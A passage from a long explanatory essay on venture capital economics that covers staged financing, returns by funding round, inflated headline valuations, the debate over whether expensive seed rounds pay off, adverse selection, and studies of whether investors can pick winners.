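Financing risk does the most damage to novel projects because investors fund them in stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power station with a new kind of biofuel plant. Coal technology is well understood, so investors can commit all the money at once. The biofuel company needs a pilot, then a demonstration plant, then a full-size refinery, and investors want the right to stop after each. That right makes the project worth starting, but it also means the company could run out of money at every stage. The most novel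 companies may therefore need hot funding markets to get started.

The model also predicts that when money is scarce, fewer companies will get funding but those that do will raise more at once. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give only anecdotal evidence for this. In 2009, some investors reportedly agreed to invest only if the company took enough money to last several years.

### Why investors keep paying

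All of these calculations assume that the investor stops when a project fails its test. In the original example, the $50 test earned $39 on average. Nine in ten projects fail, and each failed project the investor continues with wastes another $110. Continuing with two out of every five failed projects is enough to wipe out the profit.

Stopping a project is hard partly because results are rarely a clear pass or fail. A disappointing launch might mean nobody wants the product, or that the company chose the wrong customers. Kerr and colleagues note that large companies find it especially hard to end projects, because managers worry about their careers and the company can always find a little more money. Venture firms often bring in a new investor at each round, so that someone with no past decision to defend judges the company. Some of the best venture firms abandon projects at among the highest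 rates.

Investors may also have a good reason to be patient, because founders don't want to lose their company after one bad result and may prefer an investor who promises to keep funding it. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf worked out what that promise costs in *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), an early draft of the cloud-computing study. The investor will lose more on the failures, and so must own a larger share of the successes. The promise costs more when a first test can reveal more, because the investor gives up the chance to act on the result.

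An investor can't easily be patient with some founders and ruthless with others, since founders choose investors partly by reputation. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors who promise not to cut off funding will tend to choose safer companies. They mention Founders Fund as an investor with a founder-friendly reputation, and the fund boasted in its manifesto that it had never removed a founder. But the fund also calls for bets on difficult new technology in the same manifesto. These positions are compatible if the fund leaves founders in charge but is still willing to refuse them more money.

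## What later investors pay for proof

An investor who waits for a company to pass more tests avoids many failures but pays a much higher price for each share. Waiting makes sense if the chance of success rises faster than the price.

### One exit, two prices

Suppose a company sells for $10 billion. A seed investor who bought in at a post-money valuation of $20 million, and whose stake was diluted by 60% in later rounds, makes 200 times their money. An investor who waited until the Series D, bought in at a post-money valuation of $2 billion and was diluted by 10% makes 4.5 times their money.

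If companies that miss this exit return nothing, the seed investor breaks even when 0.5% of investments succeed, while the Series D investor needs about 22%. Leaving time aside, the seed investment is better only if its chance of the $10 billion exit is more than 2.25% of the Series D investment's chance, because the Series D return of 4.5 times the investment is 2.25% of the seed return of 200 times. For example, if the Series D company has a 40% chance, the seed company needs a chance of more than 0.9%.

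If every company that sells for $10 billion first raises a Series D like this one, then after that round the seed investor and the Series D investor own shares in the same company and face the same odds. Those odds cancel out when we compare the two, so the seed investor does better if more than one seed company in 44 reaches the Series D.

That is a high bar for companies picked at random, because the seed stake is worth 44 times its cost by the Series D, and only about 4% of financings in the Correlation Ventures count returned 10x or more. The example leaves out smaller exits, which would add to both investors' returns.

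The share of companies that must reach the Series D also depends on the seed and Series D valuations. If the seed valuation is $40 million instead of $20 million, one company in 22 has to reach the Series D. Seed valuations differ that much between companies of the same age. If the seed valuation stays at $20 million but the Series D valuation doubles to $4 billion, one in 89 is enough.

Seed investors also wait longer for their money. Suppose the seed investor holds for ten years and the Series D investor for four, and both could earn 15% a year elsewhere. A dollar would grow to $4.05 in ten years at that rate, so the seed investor's 200x is worth 49x in today's money. The Series D investor's 4.5x is worth 2.6x.

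| Return available elsewhere | Seed break-even | Series D break-even | Seed companies that must reach the Series D for seed to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 0.5% | 22% | 1 in 44 |
| 15% a year | 2.0% | 39% | 1 in 19 |
| 25% a year | 4.7% | 54% | 1 in 12 |

### What each round has earned

If investors priced every round correctly, neither stage would be a bargain. Economists have tried to test this, but the valuations they can see over-represent successful companies. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) corrects for this bias, using data on 16,613 financing rounds at 7,765 companies from 1987 to June 2000.

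In his example, companies go public as soon as their value has grown tenfold, so every measurable return is tenfold, however badly the rest do. But the share of companies that go public still shows how common such growth is. If 10% do so within a year, 10% of all companies must have grown at least tenfold in that year.

In Cochrane's full model, each company's value rises or falls at random every three months. A higher value makes the company more likely to go public, be acquired or raise money, and less likely to close. Cochrane searched for the average growth, the size of the swings and the odds of each event that best matched the records.

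Investments that ended in a listing or acquisition with a measured return had gained 698% on average, but after the correction, the estimated average for all investments was 59% a year. Most of that 59% comes from how widely returns vary. For example, a stake that is equally likely to double or halve gains 25% on average, although a doubling followed by a halving returns it to its starting value.

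The estimates by round are below. Alpha is the part of the return that stock market movements don't explain. Both return figures are yearly averages before fees.

| | First round | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually listed | 17% | 21% | 26% | 31% |
| Went out of business | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Average return | 71% | 65% | 60% | 51% |
| Alpha | 53% | 49% | 46% | 39% |

The decline from first to fourth round fits the argument for early bets, but it is modest and uncertain. The standard error on alpha was 9.4 percentage points for all rounds combined, and the fourth-round estimate uses less than a tenth of those rounds. A difference of 14 points could easily be chance. The data also end just after the peak of the dot-com boom, although Cochrane got similar results when he dropped everything after 1997.

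Korteweg and Sorensen (2011), in *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies*, found a much steeper decline in data running to 2005. Only a fraction of the companies in their database had known valuations, and those companies were more likely to have gone public or been acquired. The researchers therefore drew a sample of 1,934 companies that had gone public or been acquired at the same rates as those in the whole database.

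Their model estimates what each company was worth every month, including months when nobody set a price. It treats the lack of a new funding round as a mildly bad sign, because successful companies raise money more often. It also accounts for the time since the last round, because most companies need more money after a year or two, however well they are doing.

They estimated an alpha of about 10.3% a month for companies at the seed stage, 4.0% at the early stage and 0.9% at the late stage. The estimate was 5.3% for mezzanine rounds, the last before a hoped-for listing, but the plausible range there is about 2% to 9%. At 10.3% a month, money more than triples in a year. But the seed estimate applies only until the company moves to the next stage, so a seed investor can't expect that return for a decade.

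The studies disagree about whether later rounds carry more market risk. Cochrane found that later rounds were less sensitive to the stock market than first rounds. Korteweg and Sorensen found no clear link to the market at the seed stage, while the value of late-stage companies moved by about 2.6% for every 1% move in the market. If Korteweg and Sorensen are right, much of what late investors earn in a rising market is a reward for market risk, which anyone can take by buying ordinary shares with borrowed money.

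Alpha also varied with the date of the investment, averaging 1.6% a month from 1987 to 1993, 5.8% from 1994 to 2000, and minus 2.7% from 2001 to 2005. The difference between the last two periods is far larger than the gap between early-stage and late-stage companies.

These figures don't measure what limited partners earned, because they leave out fees and weight small and large rounds equally. This can make a large difference. The newer *Risk-Adjusting the Returns to Venture Capital* (Korteweg and Nagel, 2013) also found that investments in start-ups did far better than their risk would predict, but that venture funds' risk-adjusted gains were close to zero.

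### What the headline valuation leaves out

The $2 billion Series D price in the example may not be what the company is worth. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares. If the company does well, they can convert these into common shares, the kind that founders and employees hold. If it does badly, they can claim their money back before common shareholders get anything, and the newest investors are often paid first.

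Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company, which gives it a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The company then sells for $300 million. An ordinary 10% stake would receive $30 million, but this investor has the right to be repaid first, so it takes back the full $100 million and leaves $200 million for everyone else. This protection makes the new shares worth more than the old ones, yet the post-money valuation counts every share at the new shares' price.

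*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) gives the example of Square, a payments company. In October 2014 it sold Series E shares for $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares and options gave a valuation of $6 billion, which the financial press reported as the company's worth. But Square had promised the new investors at least $15.46 a share in a sale and $18.56 in a stock-market listing, ahead of all other shareholders. Allowing for these promises, the paper estimates that the company was worth $2.2 billion.

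Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, 42% below the Series E price. The Series E investors still made 20%, because Square had to give them enough extra shares to bring their holding to $18.56 for each share they had bought. The extra shares diluted the other shareholders, who bore the cost. At $9, the original 388 million shares would be worth about $3.5 billion, well below the headline figure but well above the model's estimate from 13 months earlier.

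A company's headline valuation can even rise while its value falls. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during a financial crisis, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round and promised the new investors twice their money back. By the same model, the company's fair value had fallen by 67%.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied the model to 135 American unicorns, private companies with valuations above $1 billion, and found that headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value. In the paper's final draft, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) also found that common shares were overvalued by 56% and that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Fifteen per cent of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return in a listing, as Square did, and 30% had put recent investors ahead of all others.

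Late investors may therefore get a better deal than the headline price suggests. If the protections in the Series D example return half the money, on average, whenever the company misses the $10 billion exit, the investor needs a 12.5% chance of success to break even, instead of 22%.

Early investors' paper gains, on the other hand, may be overstated. Many venture funds value all their shares at the price of the latest round, even when the new shares carry protections that theirs lack. This could also distort the academic estimates, because Cochrane treated all shares as common stock, and an inflated later round would make an earlier one look more profitable. But the decline in his table comes from returns measured at a listing or acquisition, so inflated private rounds can't be the main cause.

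### Too much money for the same companies

Prices also depend on how much money investors have to spend. *Money chasing deals* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) found that when more money flowed into venture funds, those funds paid higher valuations for their new investments. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021), a review, reports that the study covered more than 4,000 companies from 1987 to 1995, and that doubling the money promised to funds raised valuations by 7% to 20%.

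Better start-ups could attract more money and deserve higher prices, which would produce the same pattern. Gompers and Lerner dealt with this by looking at money going into buyout funds, which mostly buy established companies. That money tends to rise when institutions want more private investments overall, for reasons that have little to do with start-ups. The effect on start-up prices remained. Valuation changes also seemed unrelated to how well the companies eventually did, so investors appear to have paid more for the same prospects.

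A 20% rise in price, the top of that range, raises the seed investor's break-even rate from 0.5% to 0.6% and the Series D investor's from 22% to 27%. Both need a fifth more successes, but the late investor has less room for error. At a Series D valuation of $9 billion, the investor would break even only if every company reached the $10 billion exit.

Investors often respond late to a new technology and then invest too much. *Short-Term America Revisited* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) attributes this to funds raising money only every two or three years and their investors taking years to learn how well the funds are doing. When a new technology creates good opportunities, the few funds already investing do very well. When others eventually respond, they may invest too much, especially if high share prices lead them to overestimate the opportunity.

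For example, nineteen disk-drive makers received venture money in the early 1980s, two-thirds of it in 1982 and 1983. The industry's sales grew from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, but the average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984.

A surge in venture funding doesn't always mean that investors are overpaying. When funding began to climb rapidly in the mid-1990s, many experienced investors predicted that returns would fall. Gompers and Lerner note that returns rose instead, because the internet had created more good investments than investors had money to fund. Investors who stayed away because prices looked high would have missed some of the best years in the industry's history.

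### The 2021 peak

Venture investment worldwide grew from less than $40 billion in 2009 to more than $250 billion in 2019. Janeway and colleagues suggest that this was partly because low interest rates led investors to seek higher returns. Looser American securities rules had also made it easier for companies to raise large sums without going public.

Late-stage prices then reached new records. In the first quarter of 2021, the median late-stage company was worth $122.5 million before the new investment, and the average was $1.03 billion, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2021 US VC Valuations Report* (2021). A small number of very large rounds had raised the average to more than eight times the median. Investors from outside the venture industry, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, took part in nearly 90% of rounds of $100 million or more.

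The median company's valuation was also rising 115% a year between rounds, according to PitchBook's *Q3 2021 US VC Valuations Report* (2021). The median seed valuation was still only $8 million before new money, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2021 US VC Valuations Report* (2021). In the main technology hubs it was $10 million, about double what it had been six years earlier.

Shares in many companies still sell for less than they did in 2021. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports PitchBook's August 2026 figures for secondary sales on Forge, a marketplace for private shares. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sold at a median discount of 59.1% to that round's price. The median discount was 54.1% for companies that last raised in 2022 and 4.7% for 2025, and there was none for 2026.

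If the company in the earlier example lost 59.1% of its value after the Series D, the seed investor would still have about 18 times the original stake. The Series D investor, who paid a price based on continued growth, would have 41 cents for every dollar invested.

The 59.1% figure probably overstates the losses of 2021 investors as a whole, because the most successful companies have often raised money since and now appear under a later year. Some sellers may also be offering common shares, which lack the protections that late investors bought. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that a unicorn's common shares were typically worth about 36% less than the headline price even when nothing had gone wrong. PitchBook itself attributes the figure to buyers having no recent price to go by and little right to information about the company.

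Completed sales are better evidence than marketplace discounts. Capital One bought Brex, a financial technology company, for $5.2 billion, well below its peak valuation. The last investors' losses in such a sale depend on what protections they had, but those who invested when the company was valued at a few tens of millions of dollars could still make a very large profit.

The highest late-stage prices are now in AI. Dina reports that AI companies' valuations are about double those of other companies at Series A and 6.6 times as high from Series D onwards. Late buyers therefore pay most of the premium, although some have already made large paper gains. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose 5.3-fold in eight months.

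### What later investors get in return

Defenders of late investing reply that a lower multiple can still be a good deal, because later investors lose less often, wait less and can invest far more. The evidence on losses is mixed. In Cochrane's data, 9% of both first-round and fourth-round investments ended with the company going out of business. But 54% of first-round investments were in companies still private when the data ended, compared with 41% of fourth-round investments. If most of those companies eventually failed, fourth-round investors lost money noticeably less often.

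The shorter wait also makes a large difference. Suppose a late investor earns an average of 1.5x every four years and can reinvest on the same terms. After ten years, that investor has nearly 2.8 times the original sum. To match that, a seed fund that pays out only at the end of the ten years has to average 2.8x, and its winners must be ready to sell by then.

The late investor's strongest advantage is probably the size of the rounds. A seed round that sells a fifth of a company at a $20 million valuation raises $4 million, so someone with $5 billion to invest would have to fill 1,250 of them. The same money would fill 25 Series D rounds of $200 million. Nobody can carefully choose and advise 1,250 start-ups, though finding 25 good late-stage companies is also hard.

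The very high seed returns in the academic estimates apply to a small share of venture money. Korteweg and Sorensen cite figures showing that seed companies received 1% of venture dollars, while late-stage companies received half. Weighted by those shares, average alpha across all stages is about 2.5% a month, of which seed investments contribute about 0.1 percentage points.

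## Popular and overlooked companies at the seed stage

Investors who are told to bet early are often also told to bet on companies that other investors dislike, but these are separate choices. A company can be a few months old and already turning investors away. Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, raised $2 billion in its seed round, according to Carta's *Seed Stage Startups Are Historically Expensive Right Now*. A company that has raised several rounds can still be unpopular, as SpaceX was after its failed launches in 2008.

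Graham's and Gibney's arguments depend on investing both early and in unpopular companies, because unpopularity keeps the early price low. A seed investor who buys a popular company pays more, and does better than one who buys an overlooked company only if the popular company's prospects are sufficiently better to justify the higher price.

Researchers can't easily see how many investors wanted to join a seed round, so they use the company's valuation as a stand-in and call the rounds with the highest valuations "consensus" rounds. This measure is rough because a high valuation may also mean that the company already has customers or is raising an unusually large sum.

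### Do expensive seed rounds do better?

PitchBook, AngelList and Carta have published competing conclusions about popular and overlooked seed-stage companies, and all three sell to the industry they describe. PitchBook sells subscriptions to its data on private companies, AngelList handles administration for venture funds and smaller investment pools, and Carta sells software that tracks who owns a company's shares.

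PitchBook's note *Should Seed Investors Ride the High and Pay the Price?* (November 2025) found that the most expensive tenth of seed and Series A rounds did much better than cheaper rounds, with higher annualised returns and lower loss rates. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) summarised the finding as "paying up at the seed stage works".

A month after the note, AngelList published a reply, *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025), which tried to repeat the comparison with AngelList's own records and found a much smaller gap. *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* (Walker, 2026) then added figures from Carta that offer some support for each side.

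| Source | Sample | Price groups | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook's note, as Othman reports it | Seed rounds in PitchBook's database | Top tenth against the rest | Raised a Series A | Over 50% against under 30% |
| Othman (AngelList) | Over 6,000 first pre-seed or seed rounds, 2015–2021 | Tenths, sorted within each year | Ever sold shares at a price at least 10% higher | 54.9% for the top tenth, 48.5% for the rest |
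| Same | Same | Same | Worth at least 10x in November 2025 | No clear pattern |
| Walker (Carta) | 5,700 companies with seed rounds in 2016–2020 | Quarters | Ever valued as a unicorn | 0.8%, 1.5%, 2.6% and 5.6%, from cheapest to dearest |
| Same | Same | Same | Ever valued at 50 times the seed valuation | About 6% in every quarter |

The first of Othman's two main objections to PitchBook's result is that the data is old. PitchBook measured returns only on completed exits, which come mostly from seed rounds of 10 to 15 years ago, when the seed market worked differently. The objection is fair, although old rounds have the advantage that their results are final. AngelList's youngest rounds were only about four years old when Othman valued them, so many of the gains and losses were still unrealized.

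The other objection is that PitchBook often adds a company's seed round to its database only after the company has become visible, so it misses many failures. This would certainly make seed investing look too good, but it doesn't obviously explain a gap between cheap and expensive rounds. Suppose 30 of every 100 companies succeed, whatever their seed price. If the database includes every expensive round but misses half of the failures among cheap ones, the success rate will appear to be 30% for expensive rounds and 46% for cheap ones. This bias would hide an advantage for expensive rounds. The database would create a false advantage for them only if it missed a larger share of their failures, and Othman doesn't explain why it would.

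PitchBook's choice of measures is a bigger problem. Annualised returns favour quick gains, so an investment that returns five times its money in five years (38% a year) ranks above one that returns eight times in ten years (23% a year). Othman also criticises the note for using a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme results, even though they supply about half of the money in venture investing.

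AngelList's data cover only deals on its platform. Carta describes large funds taking 85% or more of the seed round in the most sought-after companies. Such rounds may never reach AngelList, so the most expensive tenth of its deals could be missing some of those companies.

Even the small advantage Othman found may partly reflect how AngelList records gains. Many seed investors buy a SAFE, a contract that turns into shares at a later round, and AngelList records a gain only when a company sells shares at a set price. Companies with expensive seed rounds are more likely to make such a sale, so AngelList is more likely to record their gains. By November 2025, 42.2% of the most expensive tenth were worth at least 10% more than investors had paid, compared with 29.4% of the cheapest tenth.

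Price made no visible difference to the share of investments that reached 10x. The most expensive tenth of companies ranked fifth among the ten groups on this measure, and the cheapest tenth ranked sixth. But each group has only about 600 companies. If 5% of them reached 10x, that would be 30 companies, and luck alone would often move the count by five or six. Either the expensive or the cheap companies could easily be 20% more likely to reach 10x without the difference showing in the data.

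### Better odds at a higher price

In Carta's data, the quarter of companies with the highest seed valuations was seven times as likely to produce a unicorn as the quarter with the lowest, but all four quarters were equally likely to produce a 50-fold rise in valuation. These results are consistent because a company with a $20 million seed valuation must reach $1 billion to rise 50-fold, while one with a $5 million valuation needs to reach only $250 million.

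Carta doesn't give the typical valuation in each quarter, but these two prices are enough for an example. Suppose a cheap company has a 0.8% chance of becoming a unicorn and a 5.2% chance of selling for $250 million, while an expensive company has a 5.6% chance of becoming a unicorn. Assume also that every other outcome returns nothing and that there is no dilution.

| Average value of a unicorn | Average return at a $5m seed valuation | Average return at a $20m seed valuation |
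|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4.2x | 2.8x |
| $2 billion | 5.8x | 5.6x |
| $3 billion | 7.4x | 8.4x |

In the first row, the cheap companies return more on average even though they are far less likely to become unicorns. A cheap company bought at $5 million that becomes a $1 billion unicorn returns 200x. Such unicorns contribute 1.6x to the average, and the $250 million sales contribute another 2.6x. The expensive companies' average return comes entirely from unicorns, which return 50x each.

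The order changes once the average unicorn is worth more than about $2.2 billion, so we can't tell which group is the better investment just by counting unicorns. Carta's count of 50-fold rises isn't enough either, because a company that rises 1,000-fold counts the same as one that rises 50-fold.

Walker used each company's highest valuation after its seed round, not what investors received. Many companies funded in 2016–2020 probably peaked in value around 2021, and some have since lost much of that value. Expensive seed rounds also tend to be larger, so the extra money may have helped some companies become unicorns. Even so, Walker concludes that buying at the expensive end "is not a dumb strategy".

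Othman's explanation is that founders keep most of the benefit of whatever makes their company attractive. Suppose a founder's record doubles the chance of success from 2% to 4%, and the valuation rises from $10 million to $18 million. The investor's average return goes up by only 11%, because the same money buys a much smaller share of the company. If prices generally work like this, expensive companies will succeed more often but be only slightly better investments. Cheap companies won't be bargains either, since most of them are cheap because they are less likely to succeed.

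Some investors can worry less about the seed price because they also invest in later rounds. Five of the 20 most active investors in seed and early-stage rounds are large firms of this kind, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. If such a firm doubles its money on a $4 million seed investment, it gains $4 million. If the seed investment also gets it a place in a later round, where it doubles $100 million, it gains another $100 million. Stanford and colleagues think this strategy works as long as the firm can identify the winners and keep investing in them. A small seed fund has to pay the same seed price without the chance to profit from a large later investment.

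PitchBook's own research gives a reason for caution about the largest seed rounds. In *The State of Consumer AI*, Bellomo and Waldock (2026) found that 16.1% of seed-funded companies in that field had failed, and that these companies had received 34.8% of the seed money. The average failed company's round was therefore about 2.8 times as large as the average surviving company's. The medians were nearly the same, at $3.9 million and $3.7 million, so a few very large rounds raised the average for the failed companies. This evidence covers only one field, and it concerns round size rather than valuation, though large rounds usually come with high valuations.

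Prices have also moved well outside the range any of these studies covers. The top 5% of seed rounds, mostly in AI, had a median valuation of $174 million in early 2026. In *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money*, Walker (2026) compared this to the frenzy of 2021.

### When there is plenty of room in the round

An investor who prefers overlooked companies has to ask why others overlooked them. The deals still open may be mostly those that better-informed people turned down, a problem called adverse selection.

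Suppose 100 start-ups are raising seed money and ten will succeed. The best-connected investors see them first and fill 20 of the rounds, including those of six of the ten successes. These investors are wrong about 14 of their 20 choices, but they leave only four successes among the other 80 companies. An outsider choosing from those 80 at random therefore has a 5% chance of picking a success, not 10%. If the outsider pays a price based on the 10% figure, the average return will be half what they expected.

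Adverse selection can hurt even an investor who chooses well. For example, a fund might like ten popular companies and ten unpopular ones, but the popular companies accept only $50,000 each from the fund, while the unpopular ones accept $200,000 each. If the popular companies return 4x on average and the others 1.5x, the 20 companies average 2.75x. The fund earns only 2x, because four-fifths of its money went into the unpopular companies.

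Popular rounds may be getting harder to join. Walker (2026), in *Can Small VC Funds Lead Competitive Seed Rounds Today*, reports that the share of a typical seed round taken by the lead investor, who negotiates the terms, has risen from half to about 60%. That leaves about a fifth less for other investors. Small funds can still lead less popular rounds, and about 60% of seed rounds in 2025 raised less than $5 million.

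The problem also affects investors who move into a new field. Othman gives the example of an investor known for consumer companies who starts backing climate technology. The investor may judge each company well, but will mostly see companies that the famous climate investors have already rejected.

An investor can still make money on a company that others have rejected. Cowan avoided Google's founders because he thought the world had enough search engines, and another investor could have examined that reason and disagreed. An investor who doesn't know why others said no is in a weaker position.

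### What cheque sizes reveal

*The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025) looked for signs of adverse selection in more than 15,000 seed investments made through AngelList up to 2022. It compared each cheque with the median cheque the same manager wrote that year. Cheques less than half the median were classed as small, and those more than twice the median as big. About 80% fell in between.

Small cheques did best, with an advantage that Othman gives as "1.17x", presumably meaning returns 17% higher. Big cheques beat typical ones by just 1% on average, though they should have done best if managers put more money into their best ideas and could tell which those were. A few lucky investments don't seem to explain the small cheques' advantage, because the return that a quarter of investments exceeded was also highest for small cheques. But small cheques also lost money slightly more often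 than the others, and big cheques did so least often.

Othman's explanation is that a small cheque takes almost as much work as a large one, so a manager who likes a company would normally invest more. A small cheque therefore often means that other investors had taken most of the round. Managers told Othman that this was the most common reason for writing one. Large cheques may suffer from the winner's curse. The manager is keen on the company, but being able to invest so much suggests that other investors are not.

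The study doesn't record why each cheque was small, however. Some managers may have made small bets on risky companies they were unsure about, which would also produce more losses and a few larger gains. AngelList also has a commercial interest in the result, since many of its customers write small cheques.

If Othman is right about the reason, the finding seems to conflict with AngelList's other study, in which expensive rounds were only slightly better. Both can be true if founders don't charge the highest price they could get. A founder with offers of $10 million for a $3 million round might keep the valuation moderate and choose the investors who seem most useful. The round is then popular but not especially expensive, and its investors get a bargain. Cheque size was in fact only weakly correlated with valuation (0.10).

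This bargain is hard to exploit. If a $10 million fund can invest only $25,000 in a company that returns 20x, it receives $500,000, or 5% of the fund. Othman suggests that the advantage persists partly because managers have little reason to pursue it.

Othman also tested whether individual managers were good at deciding how much to invest. For each of 56 managers, Othman shuffled the same cheques among the same companies 1,000 times. Managers on average did slightly worse than the typical shuffle. Only three beat 60% of the shuffles both before 2020 and afterwards, though about nine would have done so by chance. These managers may still have been good at choosing companies, but they showed no sign of knowing which of their choices deserved the most money.

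## Whether investors can pick winners early

An investor may have a good record because they judge companies well, because founders offered them better companies than other people saw, because they helped ordinary companies do well, or because they were lucky.

For someone who wants to start investing early, it matters which of these explains past results. An investor can use good judgement from the first day, but access to sought-after companies usually depends on a reputation that newcomers don't have.

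### Real portfolios and random ones

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* tests for skill by comparing investors' choices with random ones. It covers 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors in Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds.

For each investor, the researchers created 1,000 imaginary portfolios by replacing every company the investor had backed with a random one from the same industry and region that had raised money in the same year. An investor who had backed four health companies in one region in 2016, for example, would get four random health companies from that region and year.

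A company's score was the amount it raised in its next round divided by the amount it raised in the current one. A company that raised $2 million and then $10 million scored 5, and one that raised nothing more within three years scored zero. Each portfolio's score was the average of its companies' scores.

The real portfolios looked much like the random ones. From the seed round to Series C, the share of portfolios that scored 5 or more was statistically indistinguishable from chance. About 18% of portfolios scored zero because none of their companies raised another round. The investors did about 2% better than chance on this measure.

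The researchers also tested whether the best investors had done better than luck would explain. In a group this large, some people will have superb records by chance. If 8,249 people each toss a coin ten times, about eight will get ten heads. The researchers compared the top investor's result with the best result expected from the same number of random portfolios, and did the same for every other rank. Investors near the top scored slightly lower than expected from luck alone.

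Investors may still choose better than chance, because every random pick was a company that somebody had already funded. Suppose 1,000 start-ups ask for money and 50 of them would succeed. If investors fund 200, including 40 of the 50, the success rate rises from 5% among all applicants to 20% among funded companies. A random draw from the funded companies would also succeed 20% of the time, so the test can show whether some investors choose better than others, but not how well they choose as a group.

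It could also miss fairly large differences between investors. Suppose everyone backs 20 companies, and half of investors pick a big winner 6% of the time and the other half 4%. About 7.9% of portfolios would then contain at least three winners, compared with 7.5% if everyone had a 5% success rate. Luck could easily hide such a small gap, even among 8,000 investors, although the better half finds 50% more winners.

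The score is a rough substitute for returns. The researchers had no valuations, so they assumed that companies sell the same fraction of their shares in each round. The score also ignores exits. Sequoia's investment in Google would have scored zero, because Google never raised another private round.

Better judgement, access or help would each tend to raise an investor's score, so the test could not have distinguished between them. The researchers found little sign of any of them, but warn against concluding that individual investors have no skill.

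### What partners thought when they invested

Kerr and colleagues studied investors' judgement more directly, using records from a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The records included the scores its partners gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual return multiples was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Companies that returned more than three times the money had received much the same range of scores as companies that lost money. In a group of angel investors, who invest their own money, the correlation between initial interest in a company and its success was below 0.1.

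Even investors who knew each company's exact chance of success might give scores that have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the results. Suppose half of a firm's companies have a 3% chance of a huge success, the other half have a 7% chance, and all the failures return nothing. If the partners knew which companies were in which half, the correlation between their scores and the results would still be only about 0.09, because luck decides most of the results. But if the successes were all the same size, putting all the money into the better half would return 40% more on average than spreading it evenly.

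The scores also cover only companies that the partners had decided to fund. Judgement may matter most when investors decide which companies to reject, and these records can't show whether it does. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most points, because nearly all of them are tall.

### The companies an investor turned down

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, could also study the rejected companies because a small Chicago firm that invests in very young companies in the American Midwest gave them its records for 2015 to 2021. In that time, the firm considered 8,815 companies, closely analysed and scored 366, and funded 114.

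The table shows how the companies had done by March 2024. It leaves out companies the firm rejected for being outside the Midwest or too far along.

| | Not analysed closely | Analysed but rejected | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 5,041 | 244 | 114 |
| Raised over $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised over $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised over $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
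| Raised over $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Closed or raised nothing since 2020, and not acquired | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm seems to have shown some judgement in choosing both which companies to analyse and which to fund. It gave no money to the 244 companies it analysed and rejected, so its investment can't explain why they did better than the companies it barely looked at. Some of that gap may have little to do with quality, though, because the firm also dismissed companies for being in the wrong industry or at too early a stage.

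Even so, the firm missed most of the successful companies, funding less than a tenth of those that raised over $10 million. About 350 of the companies it didn't analyse closely raised that much, compared with fewer than 40 of those it funded, although a funded company was more than four times as likely to do so.

The firm's help is harder to rule out as a reason for the success of the companies it funded. The firm rarely led rounds or took board seats in its early years, and its first investment in a company averaged only about $110,000. But it helped promising companies find their next investors, and the study measures success mainly by how much companies raised. Jang and Kaplan think selection is the better explanation, partly because most of the companies the firm analysed and rejected also found venture investors who could help them.

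The firm scored companies on their team, market, product and prospects for a sale or another round. A high team score predicted that a company would raise at least $1 million, but did not predict whether it would raise $10 million or survive. The product score was a better predictor of total funding above $10 million or $25 million, and companies with good product scores were less likely to fail. The market score helped predict which companies would raise over $50 million, but only after the researchers adjusted for industry and date.

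Jang and Kaplan conclude that the venture firm they studied paid too much attention to the team. Companies with high scores for both product and market were more likely to raise large sums than the ones the firm funded. But a rule found by searching through old results usually works less well on new companies. Also, once they adjusted for industry and date, the team score no longer had a clear effect on which companies the firm funded.

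The records also contain some evidence about access. Half of the companies that other venture investors introduced to the firm later raised over $1 million, compared with fewer than 30% of those that the firm found itself or that approached it. Companies that the firm rejected as too expensive were unusually likely to raise large sums later, so a high price was some sign of good prospects.

However, companies that raise more money don't always return more to investors. By the end of 2022, the firm's 26 investments in companies that had raised at least $10 million were worth an average of 4.1 times their cost, while the 63 investments in companies that had raised less averaged 2.5 times. But one of those 63 companies sold for almost 70 times what the firm invested, even though it had raised under $1 million and would look like one of the weakest by that measure. If every investment counts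 equally, that company supplied about a quarter of the value of all 89.

### Whether good results repeat

Limited partners choosing a fund usually can't see records like these, so they look at how the firm's earlier funds have done. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar reported in 2005 that good and bad results tended to repeat from one fund to the next. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) gives the correlation between the returns of a venture firm's successive funds as close to 0.7. Mutual funds show almost no such pattern.

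Later researchers found flaws in the data behind that result. In *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) used more reliable records from limited partners, covering American venture funds that began between 1984 and 2015. They compared each fund's performance with the stock market's and ranked the fund against others that began in the same year. If past results did not predict later ones, about 25% of the successors to top-quarter funds would also reach the top quarter.

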